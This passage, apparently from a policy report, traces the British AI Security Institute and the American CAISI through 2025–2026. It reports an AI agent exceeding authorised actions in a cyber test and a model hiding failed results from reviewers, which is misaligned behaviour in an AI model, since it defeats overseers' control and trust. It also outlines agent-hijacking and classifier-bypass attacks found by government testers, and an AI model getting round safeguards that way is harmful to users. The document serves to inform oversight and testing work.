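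On 12 October, a month after the Mythos 5.1 affair began, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the next day that ministers were planning changes to legislation and a new way of responding to AI incidents. Neither Narayan's statement nor the reported plans amount to a promise about the institute. The measures the Prime Minister's Office listed on 30 November include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but nothing that would give the institute a legal basis or the power to demand models.

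MPs and ministers often discuss a statutory footing for the institute and a power to demand models as if they were one proposal, but they solve different problems. A statutory footing would protect the institute's existence. Ilott and Leung welcomed that idea in 2024, but two years later it has not become law. A power to demand models would only partly address what happened in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't prevent the White House from telling an American company to refuse. The company would then have to defy one of the two governments, probably Britain's, because the British market is smaller.

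### The directors' letter of November 2026

The institute's two directors, de Zoete and the research director Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November. His office published the four-page letter the next afternoon, while he was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons' other committees.

Most of the letter concerns recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The directors wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. The prospect of self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two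 of the figures behind this. Anthropic's models led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

The companies chose to release both numbers. This was the subject that alarmed the directors most, and they had to rely on what the companies were willing to make public.

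To measure models' hacking ability, the institute's staff track the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Doubling every eight months amounts to a little under threefold growth in a year, compared with more than fivefold for doubling every five months.

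*Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the directors' view that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also said that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They warned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it had begun, which is an argument against waiting for proof.

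The institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why the directors doubt that AI can safely be left to supervise AI. According to Faisal, the model missed safety violations in 19% of transcripts known to contain them, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The model also hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that it was being examined. A model that suspects a test may behave better, which weakens any reassuring result.

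Burnham based a programme on the letter. He read its main conclusion to the committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also set out four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 to agree in 2027: that people can control AI, that developers are open about its dangers, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of criminal hands. He told the MPs that it was not "all doom", and that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He offered the institute's help to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation, which remains voluntary for the companies.

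### Freedom to give unwelcome findings

On its face, the letter is strong evidence that government scientists can tell their government alarming things and that the public can hear them too. Two civil servants told the prime minister that the most advanced technology his government is trying to attract may escape human control, and anyone could read the letter a day later.

But Burnham wanted to hear the warning. At his party conference about two months earlier, he had promised to use the G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and to seek a global code. The dates also suggest that his office was preparing an announcement. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the directors signed their letter on the Sunday, and the letter, the press release and the hearing all came on the Monday. His views may not have changed what the directors wrote, but the institute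 published the letter because he asked it to, and there might have been no letter if he hadn't. Because the warning supported his policy, this case can't show what would happen to one that didn't.

The institute's disclosure of its own mistake is better evidence, because no minister gains from that kind of announcement, least of all while the department responsible is being broken up. On 28 July, about a week after Burnham took office, an AI agent went beyond what staff had authorised during a cyber test. The institute made this public, as Dunton reported in August in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and admitted that active monitoring, which it now plans to introduce, would have caught the behaviour sooner.

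The institute's public warnings also predate Burnham. It published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, when Starmer's government was presenting AI mainly as a source of growth. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan praised the report as evidence that would support "growth, better public services and national renewal". So ministers with rather different priorities have found the institute's warnings useful.

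The institute has not yet published a finding that would make ministers abandon a policy or lose an investor. It might, for example, find that an AI system in a British ministry is unsafe, or report a dangerous flaw in a company's model in the week the company announces a new London office. If officials had suppressed a finding like that, the public would see no trace of it, and the institute already keeps some of its work secret for good reasons.

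In the letter, the institute tells Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee that AI does what people want. This is awkward for him because his first guardrail requires it. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Its staff will have to decide how plainly to say that, on present knowledge, no developer can meet the first of them.

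## The United States recasts its institute, 2025

Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in a single speech, but the American institute's future remained unclear for more than four months after Donald Trump's inauguration. During that time its director left, and reporters twice had reason to think that the new administration saw no need for the institute.

### January to March

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. This ended a requirement for companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the revocation did not end the institute, which the Commerce Department could keep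 running without the order. Three days later Trump signed his own order calling for a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI, which his advisers took six months to produce.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. She wrote on LinkedIn that its "future is bright", but Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) described the new administration's plans for the institute as unclear. NIST's director had resigned at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head.

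Two days after Kelly's departure, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) that the administration had cancelled the institute's trips to the AI Action Summit, and that Vice President JD Vance would go with officials from the White House science office instead. The institute had a particular reason to attend, because in November 2024 it had become the first chair of an international network of similar bodies, and NIST had said then that the network would plan its work towards the Paris summit.

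The worst threat came on 19 February, when Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of a programme that subsidises chip manufacturing. The administration was targeting employees on probation, which usually lasts for the first year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. It could therefore have lost most of its staff to a NIST-wide rule without anyone deciding to close it, and Axios already described it as "gutted".

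Outside groups tried to save the institute with arguments that a Republican administration might accept. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, called the cuts "a gift to China".

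The institute survived, although NIST cut jobs, as the trade publication Biometric Update reported in March. It is unclear how many scientists the institute lost, but it kept enough to test new products from OpenAI and Anthropic in the months that followed. There was also upheaval at the top of NIST. In June, Burkhardt, the acting director, presented seven leadership changes, six of which were acting appointments, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel.

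Howard Lutnick may be part of the reason the institute survived. The Senate confirmed him as Commerce Secretary the day before the Axios report. At his hearing three weeks earlier, he had praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI. He had also said he wanted the rest of the world to follow "light-touch" American standards for AI, like those for cybersecurity. Such standards would have been hard to develop without people who knew how to test a model.

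### New terms for partner scientists

In early March NIST sent new terms to the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that do research with it. Wired reported the changes in an article reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to bring, and it now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped work on tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label it as synthetic. In 2023 the Commerce Department had made standards for authenticating AI-generated content one of the institute's first jobs.

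Wired reported that NIST had rewritten a research agreement. Biometric Update described this more broadly as an order to scientists to remove the terms from their objectives, which sounds like a ban on studying safety. The instruction was almost certainly real. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) separately reported in April that Trump's directive on ideological bias was reaching government scientists and their partners. The instruction's effect on research is harder to establish, though a university hoping to work with the institute could easily see which proposals the institute was now unlikely to welcome.

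NIST kept bias as a subject but changed which bias mattered, so its scientists and their partners would now have to judge which of a model's answers were ideological. Kyle had avoided giving his own scientists that kind of task by removing bias from the British institute's remit about three weeks earlier.

### Lutnick's statement, duty by duty

On 3 June Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone, so it is hard to see how this applied to it.

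NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarises the institute's earlier mission, set out in a May 2024 strategy. The goals were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread safety practices, and support coordination on safety between institutions. The comparison below sets Lutnick's list against that mission and the institute's work in 2024.

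| Duty | Position in 2024 | Result in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Be industry's main contact point in government | Worked with companies, universities, nonprofits and foreign institutes | New |
| Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Developed and spread safety practices | Kept, but for "security" |
| Make voluntary agreements and test for cyber, biological and chemical risk | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August | Kept |
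| Compare American and adversaries' AI, and track its adoption | Not among the three goals | New |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not among the three goals | New |
| Coordinate tests with defence, energy, security and intelligence agencies | Led a taskforce of such agencies from November | Kept |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards | Chaired the international network | New |
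| Advance the science of AI safety | First of the three goals | Dropped |
| Develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | In the remit since 2023 | Dropped |

The duties Lutnick kept cover most of what the technical staff were already doing, but he narrowed the testing by telling the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Testers can measure those fairly directly by setting a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate before it happens, and Lutnick did not mention it. The centre's managers could still have included it, since his list gave only examples.

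Becoming industry's main contact point changed the centre's position more than any single test did. Lutnick made one body responsible for both testing and industry relations, whereas Kyle's department had at least kept its partnership with Anthropic in a separate unit from the testers. Officials who are meant to help companies may hesitate to tell them that a product is dangerous. However, companies can refuse to be tested, and they are more likely to agree if they find the testers useful.

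The instruction to resist foreign regulation was the sharpest break from the institute's earlier work. In 2024 the institute had been building common methods with scientists from other governments in its network, which included the European Union. Now it was also to argue against some of those governments' laws, and the European Union had passed an AI law.

The next day, Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, pointed out a contradiction in Lutnick's statement. Lutnick had said that the centre would hold AI systems to national security standards, but also that standards would no longer limit innovators.

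### The Action Plan

Trump's advisers published their plan in July. In The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), they gave the centre more than a dozen jobs, some to lead and others to share with bigger agencies:

- test the most advanced American models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers;
- test adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points;
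- help other federal agencies evaluate the AI they use, and bring them together with researchers at least twice a year;
- help American AI companies protect themselves from hackers and insiders;
- help write standards for high-security data centres and for responding to AI incidents;
- work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability, control and robustness.

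The work with DARPA is surprising because it covers interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control, and robustness (a model's resistance to attack or manipulation), all of which have long been part of AI safety research. The advisers justified the programme by pointing out that nobody can reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use in defence. So the administration was willing to support some research it no longer called safety, at least where the armed forces might need it.

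Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing for national security risks but warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The plan set no budget for the centre's tasks, but it made recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for agencies and listed the centre among the places that needed them. Five months earlier, NIST had been preparing to dismiss its newest recruits.

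The advisers also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. This suggests that the advisers were more interested in the political message than in the text.

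### Testing with OpenAI and Anthropic

The centre continued to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Under the 2024 agreements, the institute would have access to major new models before and after their release, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of what government testers had found.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer and visits websites for a person. Early access helped the centre's staff learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other defences blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read.

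The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic gave the centre and the UK institute several versions of its classifiers, the filters that spot attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could bypass an early version by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Another attack revealed a weakness that led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of patching it. Some of the testing took place before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the government had not yet announced the US institute's future.

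The companies had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, but both accounts contain specific, unflattering details about the companies' products, which makes them fairly good evidence that the testing was serious. They also suggest that the two governments did different work. In OpenAI's account, the American centre looked for ways to break into a product, while the British institute spent months attacking the safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

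NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published two weeks later, presents the work as something Trump had asked for in the Action Plan. It also says the centre had been helping developers this way for the past year, which would mean the work started under Biden.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. It was the first time a US government agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The Action Plan had called for this kind of evaluation.

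NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that the centre built with universities and other agencies.

| What the centre measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking, where the gap was largest |
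| Cost | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreaking, or tricking a model past its safeguards | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
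| Use | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The hijacking result matters most to businesses. In the centre's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. Before it was renamed, the institute had also tried to hijack agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. NIST now credits those tests to the renamed centre.

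Anyone who downloads an open model can strip out its safeguards, so a determined criminal doesn't need a jailbreak. The jailbreaking figures matter more to companies that build services on the model and rely on it to refuse harmful requests. The cost result is based on a single cheap American model.

Politics shaped the propaganda test more than any of the others. The staff measured agreement with one government's messages, as the White House had asked, and did not look for an equivalent slant in American models. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, noted that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, which others had found producing misinformation and hateful language.

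Lutnick drew a much bolder conclusion than the centre's scientists did. He announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The scientists called their results preliminary, warned of "methodological limitations" in the measurements and said they were not endorsing any model. Within days Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, was hoping the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

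The centre's scientists do not seem to have skewed their results to suit Lutnick, since they later published findings that could reassure American users. When they tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with a larger set of questions, it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. NIST reported very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

### A new mission or the old one renamed

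Commentators had disagreed about the renaming since June. In MacKenzie's press release for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He credited this to support from both parties, and took the centre's duties as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security belonged together. The press release added that NIST's work on advanced AI dated from Trump's first term.

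Carvao took the opposite view in July. He saw a shift from managing long-term risks, with accountability to the public, towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

Carson had a reason to be generous, because he wanted the Republican-controlled Congress to give the centre money and authority, and it helped to describe the centre as something Trump had chosen to keep. But the autumn's evidence largely supported what he said about testing, since the centre was still finding serious flaws in the newest American systems.

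Carvao was closer to the truth about whom the centre served. The public learned of the flaws it found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products mainly from the companies, after they had responded to them. The government itself announced the flaws the centre found in DeepSeek's models, and quoted the Commerce Secretary on American dominance. Part of the difference is ordinary security practice, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But Lutnick's list of the centre's duties did not include warning the American public about American models.

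A change of governing party explains the American reorientation much better than it does the British one. Lutnick said he was acting under Trump's direction. The phrase "ideological bias" passed from Trump's directive to the consortium's agreement in March and then to the Action Plan in July. NIST attributed the DeepSeek evaluation to the plan. The administration kept the testing for weapons and hacking risks, which companies found useful and which was easy to defend on national security grounds.

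### The international network drops "safety"

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the American institute had been the first to chair, also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in the first week of the month, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference.

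The British institute announced the network's renaming on Monday 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The next day, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator. Ministers did not suggest that American pressure was a factor, and Britain may have acted without it, having removed "safety" from its own institute's name ten months earlier.

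When the network began in November 2024, its members agreed on four priorities, starting with AI safety research. The new name refers only to shared scientific methods, which governments can work on together even if they disagree about which dangers matter. In February 2026 the members published a list of good practices and open questions for automated testing, where a computer runs and scores the tests.

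NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American reasons for staying in the network. Officials wrote that the centre took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", in line with Lutnick's direction. They also credited the centre with founding the network, using the name it received seven months after the founding. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes how the members continued the technical work at a later meeting in Seoul.

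## The US centre in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began 2026 as a small testing office with a long list of duties from the White House. By December it had lost two directors, stopped publishing its research and been given its third name, under the same president who had reoriented it in 2025.

### Four days in April

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the centre. Burns lasted less than a week, and there are two accounts of why.

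Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post account based on anonymous sources. They said that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, 23 April, because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, as it wanted to keep contract terms that limited their use in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February and that a federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of power.

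The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department had chosen Burns but settled on someone else while he was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. According to a note under the article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving the centre. The correction suggests that he had never properly joined it.

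New federal employees spend their first days on paperwork, so a person can have started work and still be onboarding. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over who made the decision and why. The department gave no reason for dropping a person it had just chosen, whereas the Post's reason fits the rest of what was happening between the administration and Anthropic. The Post's version is more likely to be right, though it rests on anonymous sources.

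The Post's sources connected the removal to the quarrel. One could reasonably object to a recent Anthropic employee running the tests on Anthropic's models, but the Commerce Department did not raise that objection. Excluding former company staff would also rule out many of the people who know how to do this work, including Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

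### Chris Fall's three months

The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall began by expanding the centre's testing, and on 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's emphasis on innovation without guardrails.

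The announcement did not stay up long. A person familiar with the matter later told Axios that officials had ordered the centre to take it down while the White House worked out a new executive order on AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department removed the material without explanation. The agreements seem to have survived.

Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without mentioning a time limit. Either the department did not disclose in April that the appointment was temporary, or it came up with that explanation afterwards.

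Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that there still wasn't one. So for most of the second half of the year, Raman ran both the centre and NIST.

### The June executive order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), partly in response to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model, but Trump held it back over concerns that it would stifle innovation. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition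 once the period was cut to 30 days.

Trump put three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones. He gave them 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
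2. The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Trump calls these "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, so that organisations such as banks and hospitals can fix their systems first.

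Every step is voluntary for the company, and Trump specified that the order must not be read as creating a licence or permit. The three agencies must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Trump did not mention the centre in the order, although it had been testing unreleased models for the government since 2024.

| | The centre's agreements | The June order |
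|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The centre, inside NIST | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Subjects | Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Hacking |
| Access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Results | To the company; the centre published some evaluations | Classified; shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

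Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer who now works for the security company HackerOne, said in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that people would ask whether the centre's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". Some officials inside the administration had the same doubt and thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about the centre's role.

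There is a reasonable argument for the change, since the NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone and routinely handles secrets. CISA and the Treasury are harder to defend as testers. The Brennan Center pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It also said that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that Trump's order relied on existing budgets and left unclear who would do the technical work.

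The order covered only hacking and assigned nobody to test for biological weapons or loss of control. The centre therefore remained the obvious place for biological weapons testing and possibly the only civilian place for loss-of-control testing.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. The centre would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, and the pause would last while the government implemented the order. The Journal's sources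 attributed the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

That concern is a good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as how a model broke into a network or which trick got past its safeguards, but not to withhold every result. The British institute had published its findings on Mythos in April. The halt also seems to have covered Chinese models, which anyone can download and probe for weaknesses. On 1 May the centre had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Keeping the next such evaluation secret would do little for American security, and would deprive the administration of the kind of comparison Howard Lutnick had boasted about the previous autumn.

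For that reason, it seems unlikely that officials imposed the halt to bury a particular embarrassing finding. A struggle over who controls testing is a better explanation. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much of the work the public sees, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. But by mid-June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow.

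The centre had published far fewer than forty evaluations, and the best-known ones were of Chinese systems. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits it with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations", but that figure matches the count that accompanied the May agreements, which included tests of unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency about testing. Outsiders never had a right to see the results for American models and depended on the centre's discretion and on what the companies chose to reveal.

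The pause outlasted its original justification. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that month that the administration was working with companies on safety measures it kept secret. In November, the centre was still not publishing. The Associated Press described a broader halt that covered the centre's research as well as its reports on particular models.

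### Questions from Congress

The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but at least one senator objected earlier. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June.

In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Budd praised the NSA, agreed that the government needed to protect critical infrastructure, and did not attack the order. He argued that published tests help American researchers and companies, who can build on them, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. He asked the two officials to let the centre keep working alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish.

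Budd, a member of the president's party, made the case for publication in the administration's own terms, as a way to compete with China. He addressed the letter to two White House officials and only copied in Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department employs the centre's staff. Budd evidently thought Lutnick could not lift the ban. Months later the centre was still not publishing.

Other lawmakers were harsher, and Tucker reported that by early August some were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Only a law could have required the White House to respond with a report, and the bills that would establish the centre in law had not passed.

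### The Anthropic export ban

The centre's tests counted for little when a crisis came. On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the publicly available version, with more safeguards. Anthropic took both models down, and the department lifted the restrictions after about two weeks.

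The warning behind the ban apparently came from Amazon, which had raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center described the concern as a possible loophole in the limits on finding software flaws. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall had been briefed on what it could do. But it attributed the outcome to a contest for influence among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

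Fall did hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following week, while Lutnick negotiated over access to the models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. The centre supplied expertise to people who were free to ignore it. The British institute is in roughly the same position, except that it can usually tell the public what it found.

The episode does weaken one common worry about government testing, that officials whose job is to help industry will go easy on companies. The Commerce Department took two products off the market, though it did so through its statutory power to control exports, not through the centre.

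### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On the afternoon of 30 September NIST edited its main web page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence* but still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

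The order was probably the least important of the 2026 changes for the centre's daily work. It concerned vocabulary, whereas the 2025 renaming also brought a new list of duties. The new name puts "innovation" before "standards", the reverse of the 2025 name.

The legal definition could matter more than the name. AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system, while Trump uses it for existing technology. A centre for super intelligence would be limited to systems that may not exist yet if the law followed the companies' usage, but its remit would stay the same if the law followed Trump's. The 60 days ran out on 28 November. On 6 December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some federal agencies still used "AI", even though Trump had called people who avoid his term "the enemy".

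On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and Trump asked them to undertake "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check whether they do. The centre would be a natural choice to do this, since it already has agreements with five large developers.

### An informal line to the White House

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes as a task force to bring together federal AI policy and dealings with industry. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre, and the White House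 did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. No one has shown that a finding was altered, but White House officials had already muted the centre's findings in June, even though it then answered only to the Commerce Department. An informal line to the White House would mostly make this kind of interference routine, since it was already possible.

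Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre's main weakness in June was its distance from the president. Its staff had tested Anthropic's model, but people with better access to him decided what to do about it. The British institute has gained money and influence since Andy Burnham moved it into the Cabinet Office.

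But Burnham made the move in public, and his office published the institute's warning. The American arrangement is not based on any public document. If someone changes a finding as it passes through the White House, there may be no record of who did, and a congressional committee would not know which office to question.

The White House's response also gives little support to the hope that the centre will become more prominent. Asked about the centre, it talked about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, who had resisted the longer testing period, had joined that council earlier in the year. Trump could have asked the centre for the report if he had wanted to raise its profile. By November the centre had lost its public voice, and it had no permanent director and no announced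 increase in funding.

### Ten million dollars a year

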